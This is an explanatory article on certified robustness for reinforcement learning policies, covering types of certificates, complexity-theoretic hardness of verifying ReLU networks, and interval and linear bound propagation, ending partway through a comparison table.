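# Computational limits of certified robustness for reinforcement learning policies

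## What a robustness certificate for a learned policy guarantees

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions that earns a high numerical reward. It learns a policy, which is a function that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and neural networks are known to be vulnerable to attackers, who can flip the output with a tiny, carefully chosen change to the input. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change in a stated set, including changes nobody has thought of trying, can do a stated kind of harm to a given policy.

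Such proofs are often practical to compute for small networks and single decisions. The computation required grows steeply with the size of the network and the length of the episode, partly because some verification questions are hard for every possible algorithm and partly because the fast methods often return bounds too loose to prove anything. The amount of computation also depends on what is being proved, and researchers in this field use "certified" for at least four different claims.

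### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning tasks are usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At step t the agent observes the state sₜ and takes the action aₜ = π(sₜ), where π is the policy. The agent then receives the reward R(sₜ, aₜ), and the environment moves to the next state. The goal is a high total reward, the sum of γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ) over the episode. The horizon, H, is the number of steps that a guarantee covers.

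Two standard test environments serve as running examples. Farama Foundation's reference page *Cart Pole* describes a pole standing on a cart that slides along a frictionless track. The agent observes four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity) and can push the cart left or right. It receives a reward of 1 for each step. The episode ends when the pole tilts past 12 degrees, the cart leaves the range from −2.4 to 2.4, or 500 steps have passed. The second environment is Pong, the Atari table-tennis game. Farama Foundation's *Pong* specifies six actions and an observation that is a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels, or 100,800 whole numbers between 0 and 255. The agent gains a point when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle and loses one when the ball gets past its own.

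Many agents choose actions by way of a Q-function. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, so it satisfies

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)],

where E is the average over the possible next states s′. Classical Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for each state and action, and nudges every entry towards the right-hand side of this equation. That works only when the table fits in memory. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, give about 10¹²⁰ states for chess and 10¹⁷⁰ for Go. A coarse table for CartPole is at least imaginable (100 intervals per coordinate makes 100 million cells), but Pong has 256 to the power of 100,800 possible images.

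A Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes the observation and outputs an estimate for every action at once. The greedy policy takes the action with the highest estimate. People use Q-networks because they generalize to new states, but this also makes them harder to audit. An auditor could read a table line by line, whereas a network has no such entries and accepts a practically endless set of inputs.

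### What the adversary may change

Most certificates for policies cover perturbations to the agent's observations. The true state is s, the agent receives s + d, and the perturbation set contains every d whose size, or norm, is at most ε. The environment continues from s. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) call this model a state-adversarial MDP in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They illustrate it with a car that plans its route from a slightly inaccurate GPS reading and hits a wall, although the route would be fine from the reported position. Changes to the environment's physics or to the training data require other perturbation sets.

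Most certificates use one of two norms. The l2 norm, ‖d‖₂, is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l∞ norm, ‖d‖∞, is the largest change in any one coordinate. For the CartPole change d = (0.03, 0.04, 0, 0), they are 0.05 and 0.04, so the choice of norm hardly matters. The two differ much more in Pong. If pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and every value shifts by one brightness level, 1/255, the l∞ norm of the change is about 0.004 and its l2 norm is √100,800 / 255, or about 1.25. But an l2 limit of 1.25 also lets an attacker turn a single black pixel bright red and leave the rest of the screen unchanged. A certified radius, the largest ε for which a method can prove the property, is therefore meaningful only when its norm is stated.

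A certified radius is meaningless without units. In CartPole, an l∞ radius of 0.05 is 2% of the distance the cart may travel from the centre, but 24% of the angle the pole may tilt. For real sensors, a separate radius ε for each coordinate would be more useful.

### Why a failed attack is not a proof

Suppose the greedy policy picks action a* at observation s. For a perturbation d, the margin m(d) is Q(s + d, a*) minus the highest Q-value of any other action at s + d. The action is safe from change exactly when the minimum of m(d) over the perturbation set is positive.

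An attack searches for a d that makes the margin small, and the margin at each d it tries is an upper bound on the minimum. If the best attack anyone has run gets the margin down to 0.3, the minimum is at most 0.3, but it could still be negative at some d that the search never tried. A verifier computes a provable lower bound on the minimum. If that bound is positive, the action is robust. If it is −0.1, the action may still be robust, because the bound may be loose. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a systematic review of certification methods, describes attacks as overestimating the true robustness and verification as underestimating it.

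In *CROP*, which presents a framework for certifying Q-learning agents, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) list several defences that seemed effective until someone designed an attack specifically against them. They also tested nine training methods and found that agents with the same score under attack could have very different certificates.

### Four claims that go by the same name

The narrowest guarantee is that a perturbation does not change the policy's action. Wu and colleagues define this for a single state as π(s + d) = π(s) for every perturbation d with ‖d‖₂ ≤ ε. They compute a certified radius for each step of an episode, and in Pong the radius rises and falls periodically during play. Each certificate covers only one observation and does not show whether the action was good.

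Another kind of certificate guarantees that a Q-value stays above a bound. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced one such method, *CARRL*. The agent sees only a corrupted observation, and the true state lies within ε of it. For each action, CARRL computes a lower bound on the Q-value over all states within that distance, and the agent takes the action with the highest lower bound. The follow-up, *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), reports higher reward in CartPole under attack and fewer collisions in a navigation task. However, *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) points out that the bound applies to the network's estimate of the Q-value, which may be wrong. If the network overestimates a state's value, the lower bound can be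 too high as well.

Kumar and colleagues prefer to certify directly that the total reward of an episode stays above some number J, whatever the adversary does within its limits. They argue that step-by-step certificates are brittle, because one step at which the action might change can leave the whole episode without a usable guarantee. In Pong, for example, a few wrong moves do little harm while the ball is on the far side of the screen. Their adversary also has a different limit, an l2 budget B for the whole episode, which it can save for the steps that matter.

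Reward certificates bound different statistics of the reward. Wu and colleagues give bounds on the mean, on a chosen percentile and on the worst case. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the mean, and *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) bounds an exponential utility of the reward, a measure that can give bad episodes extra weight. The choice matters because a policy can have a high mean reward and still fail badly in some episodes. In CartPole, the official reward threshold for success is 475, and a policy can average 475 even if the pole falls almost at once in one episode in twenty.

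The last claim is safety in the strict sense, which means that the closed loop, the policy and its environment running together, never enters an unsafe state. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, write this as a condition on every starting state s₀ in a set X₀ and every time t, requiring that sₜ lie outside the unsafe set. Proving it means computing the reachable set (all the states that the closed loop can enter from X₀), or a larger set that is easier to describe, and checking that it contains no unsafe states. This requires a model of the environment, which the other claims often don't need, and much more computation. Landers and Doryab note that verifying H consecutive calls to a network with n neurons amounts to verifying one network with H·n neurons, so the worst case grows from 2ⁿ to 2ᴴⁿ. Only three of the tools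 that Marzari and colleagues tabulate handle more than one step.

### A robot that passes three of the four

In a simple example, a robot starts in cell 0 of a corridor of cells numbered 0 to 10 and moves one cell left or right at each step. It must never enter cell 5, a restricted zone. The designer gave the robot a reward of 1 for each step to the right but forgot about the zone, and training produced a degenerate Q-network that outputs 10 for "right" and 0 for "left" whatever it observes.

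This robot is in the restricted zone at step 5, even though its action, Q-value and total reward can all be certified over 10 steps. No perturbation changes its action, the Q-value of the chosen action never drops below 10, and the total reward (with γ = 1) is exactly 10 whatever an adversary does to the sensors. A penalty in the reward function would not necessarily help. If entering cell 5 reduced the reward by 3, the total would be 7, and a certificate that the total is at least 5 would still be valid.

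This robot is unsafe even with perfect sensors, so a lack of robustness is not the cause. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) similarly distinguishes safety, which means avoiding actions with catastrophic outcomes, from robustness, which means keeping performance reliable under uncertainty or attack. An unchanged-action certificate guarantees that a disturbance does not change the policy's action, whether that action is good or bad. It can still help establish safety. If the environment is deterministic, the start is fixed, the undisturbed run is known to be safe, and the certificate holds at every step of that run, then the disturbed run is identical and therefore also safe.

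Those conditions can easily fail. CartPole draws each of its four starting values at random between −0.05 and 0.05, so there is no single undisturbed run to certify. With continuous actions, such as a steering angle, certificates typically bound how much the action can change, and small deviations can add up. An uncorrected drift of 0.01 per step reaches 5 after 500 steps, about twice the distance at which CartPole ends the episode. Marzari and colleagues probably have cases like these in mind when they warn that a policy can be locally robust at every step and still become unsafe over a long horizon.

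### How strong the proof is

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it also settles every case, so that a failure to certify means a harmful perturbation exists. A certificate requires a sound verifier but not a complete one. Marzari and colleagues report figures that indicate roughly how much time completeness adds. They mapped the region of inputs on which VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance network, violates a required property. An exact method found the whole region in 6,352 seconds. PREMAP, which uses linear bounds, covered 90.8% of it in 12.8 seconds with no errors. RF-ProVe, which uses sampling, covered 90.5% in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%.

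That last method gives up a little soundness for speed. Li and colleagues call a verifier deterministic if it never certifies a non-robust input, and probabilistic if its random sampling may lead it to do so with some small probability α, say 0.1%. Because these error probabilities add up, 500 separate certificates at 99.9% confidence, one for each step of a CartPole episode, guarantee only 50% confidence that all of them are correct. Researchers also use "probabilistic" for methods that bound the probability that the agent acts unsafely under random disturbances, although the proof of such a bound may be certain.

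### The vocabulary of hardness

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time to solve them grows with the size of the input. Here, the input is the network and the description of the perturbation set.

P contains the yes-or-no questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time, such as whether a network prefers "left" at a given observation. NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does some d within ε change the action?" is in NP, because running the network on such a d confirms that the action changes. coNP contains the questions whose "no" answers have short evidence of this kind. Certification asks whether every d within ε is harmless, so it is in coNP, because one harmful d shows that the answer is "no". No known form of proof stays short for every "yes" answer. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least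 as hard as every problem in NP. Most researchers believe, though no one has proved, that no polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-hard problem.

#P is the class of counting problems, such as how many points on a grid of observations lead to an unsafe action. These can be far harder than asking whether there is one. NEXP resembles NP, except that the evidence may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. For the hardest problems in NEXP the absence of a polynomial-time algorithm is a theorem. An undecidable problem is one that no algorithm answers correctly on every input, however long it runs, and Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, treats an example that concerns recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step.

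All these results concern the worst case. An NP-hardness proof shows that, if P ≠ NP as is widely believed, no algorithm can verify every network quickly. It doesn't establish how long verifying a particular CartPole policy will take. Marzari and colleagues found that the best bound-based verifiers scaled well on small policies for CartPole and similar tasks, but this doesn't guarantee that they will scale well on other networks.

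Four families of methods produce most of the certificates in use, and they differ in which of the four claims they can support.

| Method family | How it works | What it usually guarantees | Strength of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation | Computes lower and upper limits layer by layer through the network | At one observation, the action does not change or a Q-value stays above a bound | Sound, deterministic, incomplete |
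| Branch and bound | Splits the problem into cases and discards those whose bounds already prove the property | The same as bound propagation | Sound, deterministic, complete given enough time |
| Randomized smoothing | Adds random noise to the input and uses the statistics of the outputs | For the noise-smoothed policy, the action does not change or the episode's reward stays above a bound | Probabilistic, incomplete |
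| Reachability analysis | Encloses all states that the closed loop can enter, step by step | The closed loop enters no unsafe state within H steps | Sound if the model of the environment is right, usually incomplete |

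## Why certifying a single decision is computationally hard

Suppose a CartPole agent pushes the cart left at some observation, and its designer wants a proof that no sensor error up to ε would make it push right. The proof has to cover the infinitely many points in a small four-dimensional box around the observation. If each Q-value were a linear function of the observation, the worst point would be a corner of the box and could be found from the signs of the coefficients. But a neural network's output bends in many places, and the number of ways the bends combine can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

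### The question, and what counts as evidence

Nearly all of the theory concerns networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) to get a number z, and outputs max(0, z). ReLUs form hidden layers, each feeding the next, and the network's output is a weighted sum of the last layer's outputs plus a constant.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, states the decision problem as whether a ReLU network g satisfies g(x) ≤ τ for every input x in a box X, where τ is a given threshold. The network is safe if it does and unsafe otherwise. For the CartPole agent, g(x) is Q(x, right) − Q(x, left), τ is 0, and X contains every observation within l∞ distance ε of the original one. Ties aside, "safe" then means that the action cannot change. Pong has six actions, so certifying a decision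 in Pong requires solving five such problems, one for each alternative to the chosen action.

A single harmful input is enough to show that the network is unsafe, and a computer can check that input by running the network. A harmful input might need infinitely many decimals, but *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) uses a classical fact about piecewise linear functions to show that if any harmful input exists, there is also one whose coordinates are fractions of manageable length.

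A proof that the decision is safe can be very long. If a ReLU's z keeps the same sign over the whole box, the ReLU is linear there. If z can take either sign, the ReLU is unstable, and a verifier has to consider both cases. With k unstable neurons, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations. The network is linear in each combination, so linear programming, a standard and fast optimization method, can find the largest output. A list of all the combinations with their largest outputs would prove safety, but for 100 unstable neurons the list could have about 10³⁰ entries.

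Many safe networks have far shorter proofs than that, but it would be very surprising if all of them did. The safety question is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as anything in coNP. If every safe network had a short proof, NP and coNP would be the same class, which few researchers believe.

### A logic formula as a network

Theorists usually show that a problem is hard by rewriting instances of a known hard problem as instances of it. The standard choice is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula has n variables, each true or false, and m clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or". A literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of the variables satisfies every clause. There are 2ⁿ assignments, and all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

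Soltanalian's construction, from July 2026, is about as simple as such a rewriting can be. Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The value of the literal X is x, and the value of "not X" is 1 − x. Each clause gets four ReLUs:

- Three literal units, one per literal, compute ReLU(literal value − 1/2). Each has weight 2/3 in the output.
- One overflow unit computes ReLU(average of the three literal values − 1/3). Its weight in the output is −1.

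For the clause (X1 or X2 or X3), the arithmetic is as follows.

| Input | Literal units × 2/3 | Overflow unit × (−1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

The literal units add 1/3 for every true literal, and the overflow unit subtracts 1/3 for every true literal after the first. The clause therefore contributes 1/3 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

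But the box also contains fractional inputs, and the construction would fail if one of them could produce a higher output than every true/false assignment. At (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), the literal units output 0 and the overflow unit outputs 1/6, so the network outputs −1/6, which is lower than any output in the table. Soltanalian proves that, in general, rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers the output. If an input lies at distance δ from its rounded value, each occurrence of that variable in the formula lowers the output by δ/3. A fractional value can also make a false clause partly true, but this raises the output by at most δ/3 per occurrence, and only in clauses that are false after rounding, so the total gain never exceeds the total loss.

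It follows that, for any formula with m clauses,

maximum output over the box = (m − u*) / 3,

where u* is the fewest clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied. Soltanalian also tested the identity on 18 random formulas, whose networks had 72 to 188 ReLUs, and an exact optimizer agreed with it to within about 10⁻¹⁴.

For example, with three variables and all eight clauses that they allow, every assignment violates exactly one clause, so the largest output is 7/3. If a second copy of another clause replaces the one that (0, 0, 0) violates, then (0, 0, 0) satisfies every clause and the largest output rises to 8/3. With τ = 5/2, the original network is safe and the altered one is unsafe, although they differ in only four of their 32 ReLUs. A verifier can try all eight corners of the box when there are three variables, but 300 variables give about 10⁹⁰ corners.

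For a general formula, a threshold between (m − 1)/3 and m/3 makes the network unsafe exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. A verifier that settled every such question in polynomial time would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time and prove that P = NP. A two-action Q-network can compute this function as the difference between its outputs.

### Hardness under tighter restrictions

A hardness proof is more informative when its networks are more ordinary. Katz and colleagues gave the original proof for ReLU networks in the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) point out in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that this proof used one hidden layer but needed more outputs than inputs. Certifying an action needs only one output, the difference between two Q-values.

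Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved that exact certification is hard for networks with a single output, though with no limit on the number of layers. They also proved that approximation is hard. Let r₀ be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's decision, and let r ≤ r₀ be the radius that a verifier certifies. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that r₀/r stays within (1 − o(1)) ln n, where n is the number of neurons and o(1) vanishes as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2. As a rough illustration (the theorem describes growth and doesn't fix the ratio for any one size), a fast method that certified a radius of 0.01 could not guarantee that r₀ was below 0.09. The theorem applies to the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, while most certificates for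 policies use l2 or l∞.

The case of one hidden layer and one output remained open until Froese and colleagues settled it in 2024. They started from a problem about graphs whose edges have positive or negative weights: can the vertices be split into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight? The network has one input per vertex. For an edge of weight w between vertices i and j, it adds

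w · (ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ)) = w · |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

If the inputs are 1 for one group of vertices and 0 for the other, the output is the total weight of the edges between the groups. Take three vertices with weights w₁₂ = 3, w₁₃ = −2 and w₂₃ = −2. The input (1, 0, 0) separates vertex 1 from the other two and gives an output of 3 − 2 = 1, so the answer is yes.

This network has no biases, so shrinking the input shrinks the output in proportion. The input (0.001, 0, 0) gives 0.001, which is still positive. Froese and colleagues use this property to prove that verification is coNP-hard for every input set that contains an open set, such as a ball or box of any size. A smaller ε therefore does not remove the hardness. It can still matter in practice, because the hard networks have all their bends at the centre of the perturbation set, whereas a trained policy has bends in many different places,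 and a smaller box usually leaves fewer neurons unstable.

Verification is NP-complete even for narrow networks. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* for networks with four neurons per layer and a single input between 0 and 1. Because there is only one input, they encode a whole truth assignment as one number in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. The network extracts one digit at a time and records which clauses hold. They leave out the digits 0 and 2 because a ReLU network is continuous. It can't jump from one digit's value to another, so it needs gaps between valid numbers in which to change gradually.

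Those gaps create a new difficulty, since a verifier has to consider every number between 0 and 1, including numbers that encode nothing. The solution in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* is a subnetwork, two neurons wide, whose output is zero only close to the 2ⁿ valid encodings, so that an invalid input cannot pass for a solution. *Iterated Narrow Networks* reaches width 4 by another route, a simulation of Turing machines, and adds that the "for every input" version is coNP-complete. (The same paper shows that running a network for many steps makes the problem harder still, and it extends the hardness to smooth activations such as tanh.)

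Verification takes polynomial time for networks with one neuron per layer. Its complexity is still unknown for networks with two or three neurons per layer and arbitrary inputs in [0, 1]. The constructions are also very deep, because their number of layers grows with the number of variables times the number of clauses. Control policies usually have only a few layers, each much wider than four neurons, so the width results matter mainly because they rule out a theorem that narrow networks are easy to verify.

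### Whether a short observation helps

The clause network needs one input for every variable. CartPole has four inputs, and many other control tasks also have few, so perhaps this hardness does not apply to agents for these tasks.

Having few inputs makes certification considerably easier for a network with one hidden layer. Each neuron bends the output along a hyperplane, and n hyperplanes cut a d-dimensional space into far fewer than 2ⁿ regions when d is small. 64 on/off switches have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ settings, but 64 neurons with 4 inputs produce at most 679,121 regions, few enough for a computer to solve a linear program for each.

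Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give the general version. Their algorithm finds the regions created by the first hidden layer, cuts each of them up along the bends of the next layer, and so on. For d inputs and ℓ layers (ℓ − 1 hidden layers of width n, plus the output layer), it takes time

n^((ℓ−1)d) · poly(N),

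where N is the length of the problem's description in bits. For a fixed d and a fixed number of layers this is polynomial. But the number of hidden layers multiplies the exponent. With 4 inputs and hidden layers of 64 neurons, the leading factor is about 1.7 × 10⁷ for one hidden layer, 2.8 × 10¹⁴ for two and 4.7 × 10²¹ for three. These are upper bounds, and the actual number of regions inside a small box may be much lower.

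A better algorithm would keep d out of the exponent of n, with a running time such as 2ᵈ times a fixed polynomial. A problem is called fixed-parameter tractable if it has an algorithm like this, where the parameter (here d) affects the running time only through a separate factor. Froese and colleagues show that verification is very unlikely to be fixed-parameter tractable, because it is W[ℓ−1]-hard. W[1], W[2] and so on are classes of increasing difficulty, and most researchers believe that their hardest problems are not fixed-parameter tractable. A second result relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT has no algorithm much faster than exponential in the number of variables. If this is true, then for any fixed number of layers the exponent has to grow in proportion to d, and going through all the regions is essentially the best possible method.

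Certifying a single decision can be hard even when the network has few inputs, because one input can encode a choice among many options. The proof starts from a graph whose vertices have k colours, and asks whether it contains a group of k vertices, one of each colour, in which every two share an edge. The corresponding network has one hidden layer and k inputs, and the value of each input selects a vertex of one colour. The network's largest output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the graph contains such a group, and at least 1 lower if not. With k = 4, the verifier has to determine whether the largest output is 10 or at most 9, which amounts to a search through all combinations of four vertices, one of each colour. A similar proof shows that it is NP-hard even to approximate a network's largest output within any multiplicative factor.

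Low dimension therefore makes verification easier for agents like the one in CartPole, provided that their networks are shallow. If the depth can grow, verification is NP-hard even with a single input. These results don't help with an agent that observes all 100,800 numbers of a Pong image if every pixel may change independently. However, the relevant dimension d is the number of independent directions in which the observation can change. If the only disturbance in Pong were a uniform shift in brightness, the perturbation set would be a line and d would be 1.

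### Noise on the weights

Hard instances might be atypical, because their weights are exact fractions chosen to fit together perfectly, unlike the weights of a trained network. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programming takes exponential time on specially constructed problems but is fast in practice. Spielman and Teng explained this in 2004 by showing that adding a little random noise to any problem's coefficients makes the expected running time polynomial.

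Soltanalian tests the same idea on ReLU networks. An adversary picks a network with coefficients between −1 and 1, and then every weight and bias receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. At σ = 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time for every network the adversary might pick, even if the networks have only one hidden layer. The result assumes that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomized algorithms solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. This assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP and about as widely accepted.

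The proof relies on Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas in which some assignment satisfies every clause from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than nine-tenths of them. By the identity for clause networks, the largest output is 20m/60 for the satisfiable formulas and at most 18m/60 for the others. Soltanalian puts the threshold at 19m/60, which leaves a margin of m/60, or about 0.017m, on either side. The noise affects up to 14m + 4 coefficients, so its total effect also grows with m, but the paper's bound on that effect averages about 0.009m. The probability that the noise makes the answer wrong is at most e^(−m/8).

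The argument would fail without the gap. Soltanalian built networks from up to 128 identical blocks and measured how much noise the bound could tolerate. When every block contained an unavoidable violation, the tolerable noise stayed near 0.0011 regardless of the number of blocks. When only one block did, the tolerable noise fell from about 0.0012 for a single block to 0.0000085 for 128. Noise may therefore still make many of the classical hard instances easy, though not all of them.

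The paper is an unrefereed technical report, and Soltanalian acknowledges substantial use of language models in exploring the proof and drafting the text. A reader can check the clause identity by hand in an hour. The noise theorem also involves rounding, sampling and running-time arguments, so it deserves more caution until other specialists have checked it.

### Counting the harmful inputs

A designer who learns that a policy is unsafe will probably want to know how often it goes wrong, because one harmful observation in a trillion may be tolerable even if one in ten is not. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the task of counting all inputs that violate a property and reports that it is #P-complete. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same definition to learned policies.

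The clause network shows why counting harmful inputs is hard. Let each input variable be 0 or 1, so that the set of inputs is finite, and set τ just below m/3. An input then exceeds the threshold exactly when it satisfies the formula. The number of harmful inputs therefore equals the number of satisfying assignments, and counting those is the standard #P-complete problem. In the altered example with eight clauses, the count is one.

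Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. For example, if every clause has only two literals, a fast algorithm finds a satisfying assignment whenever one exists, but counting the assignments is still #P-complete. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez and colleagues prove that counting is also #P-complete for networks only three neurons wide when the inputs are valid base-4 encodings. They leave open whether this extends to all inputs between 0 and 1.

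However, a designer rarely needs the exact count. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues also offer a randomized method that bounds it above and below with a stated confidence, using much less computation.

### What worst-case theorems leave open

The networks in these proofs are constructed to encode logic and graph problems rather than trained as policies. A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be solvable in many practical cases. 3-SAT is the standard example of an NP-hard problem, yet engineers routinely solve industrial formulas with many thousands of variables.

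There is similar evidence for neural networks. On small networks, Weng and colleagues' fast lower bounds were only 2 to 3 times smaller than the exact minimum perturbation that Reluplex found. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez and colleagues say that their analysis does not by itself explain how solvers behave on trained networks, and Soltanalian expresses the same reservation.

No theorem shows that trained policies are easy to verify. Training for reward does nothing to limit the number of unstable neurons, and Soltanalian notes that results from verification competitions vary widely between benchmarks. The worst case is also more relevant to an auditor who receives a policy from a supplier with something to hide, since the supplier could deliberately build a network that is hard to verify.

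A useful positive theorem would need an assumption that excludes the clause networks but holds for policies people want to deploy. A clear margin between safe and unsafe is not enough alone, because the largest output in Soltanalian's hard instances is always at least 5% away from the threshold. Monotonicity is more promising, although few policies are monotone in every input. If the output rises with every input, its maximum over a box is at the corner where all the inputs are largest, so running the network once at that corner determines whether the output can cross the threshold.

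Limiting the number of unstable neurons is closer to practice. With at most 20 of them, a verifier has to check at most about a million linear cases, however large the rest of the network is. Bournez and colleagues say that this number determines how much computation complete solvers need in practice, and they list how the problem's complexity depends on it as an open question.

One could also combine several weaker assumptions. Suppose that the output changes by at most L for each unit of l∞ change in the input, and that a safe network's output always stays at least γ below the threshold. A verifier can then divide the box into small cells and run the network once at the centre of each, which takes about (εL/γ)ᵈ runs. If εL/γ is 10, that is 10,000 runs for CartPole's four inputs, but far too many for an image. The verifier also needs a proven value of L, and Froese and colleagues show that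 computing the smallest valid L is NP-hard too, so the designer would have to build a limit on L into the network from the start.

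## Fast bounds on network outputs and why they are loose

Fast verifiers avoid the exponential search by computing a bound instead of the exact answer. To certify that a policy keeps its action, they compute an upper bound on the Q-values of all other actions within the perturbation set. If that bound is below the lowest Q-value the chosen action can have, the decision is safe. A loose bound can make a safe decision fail this test.

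A small Q-network shows how this goes wrong. It observes two numbers, x and y, and the perturbation set lets each of them take any value from −1 to 1. Action 1 always has a Q-value of 2.5. Action 2 has the Q-value

ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y).

Depending on which ReLUs are on, this equals 0, x + y, x − y or 2x, and none of these can exceed 2. The network therefore takes action 1 whatever the perturbation, with a margin of at least 0.5. This proof checks each of the four cases separately, which the fast methods do not do.

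### Interval bound propagation

The fastest method pushes a range of values through the network one layer at a time. It calculates the upper limit of a weighted sum by using the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each with a negative weight. It does the reverse for the lower limit. If a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, its output lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u), and the next layer uses these limits as its input range.

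In the example, x + y and x − y both lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 2 and their sum is at most 4. Because 4 is more than 2.5, the method fails to certify action 1. An output of 4 would require x + y and x − y to both equal 2, which means x = 2, outside the box. The bound is loose because interval propagation treats x + y and x − y as independent, although both depend on the same x.

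Computing bounds for a layer that connects n neurons to n others takes about 2n² multiplications, twice as many as running the layer normally, so L such layers take about 2Ln².

### The triangle relaxation

A tighter method keeps every weighted sum exact and approximates only the unstable ReLUs. On a graph of output against input, an unstable ReLU is a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). The triangle with these three corners contains the line, and three inequalities describe it:

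ReLU(z) ≥ 0, ReLU(z) ≥ z, and ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The triangle is convex (it has no dents), so linear programming can search it efficiently. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that no convex description can be tighter if l and u are all that is known about z.

With l = −2 and u = 2, the top edge of the triangle is z/2 + 1. Adding the top edges for the two ReLUs gives

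(x + y)/2 + 1 + (x − y)/2 + 1 = x + 2,

which is at most 3. Here y cancels, as it should, but 3 is still more than 2.5. The trouble occurs at x = 1, y = 0, where both ReLUs have input 1 and output 1, while the triangles allow 1.5 for each.

The more thorough of the two ways to compute such bounds is to put all the triangles into one linear program. This program first needs l and u for every neuron, and finding their tightest values requires more linear programs. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) estimate that a network of 10,000 neurons requires roughly 10,000 linear programs per input. At their estimate of ten seconds each, one certificate takes more than a day to compute.

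The fast way, linear bound propagation, keeps only one straight line above each ReLU and one below it. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle, and the lower line is αz for some slope α between 0 and 1. To bound an output from above, the verifier replaces each ReLU with its upper line if its weight is positive and with its lower line if its weight is negative. The result is a linear function of the previous layer's weighted sums, and the verifier repeats the substitution until it has a linear function of the observation, A·s + c. The maximum over an l∞ box around s₀ is then

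A·s₀ + c + the sum of εᵢ|Aᵢ| over all coordinates i.

In the example A is (1, 0), c is 2 and s₀ is (0, 0), which gives 3 again.

Several well-known verifiers differ in their choice of α. Fast-Lin, the method of Weng and colleagues, makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, whereas CROWN and DeepPoly choose a slope for each neuron. For the two ReLUs in the example, the parallel line is z/2, which drops to −1 at z = −2 although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Fast-Lin therefore gives a lower bound of −1 on the Q-value of action 2, while α = 0 gives the correct minimum, 0. Interval propagation also gives 0, so it can be tighter than Fast-Lin even though it takes less computation.

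Salman and colleagues explain that linear bound propagation takes time quadratic in the number of layers because every layer needs its own substitution back to the input. With n neurons per layer, each step of a substitution multiplies two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ multiplications by the standard algorithm. For ten layers of 500 neurons, interval propagation needs about 5 million multiplications and linear bound propagation needs about 10 billion, which a graphics processor can still do quickly.

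| Method | Upper bound for action 2 | Certifies action 1? | Cost for L layers of n neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 4 | No | About 2Ln² multiplications |
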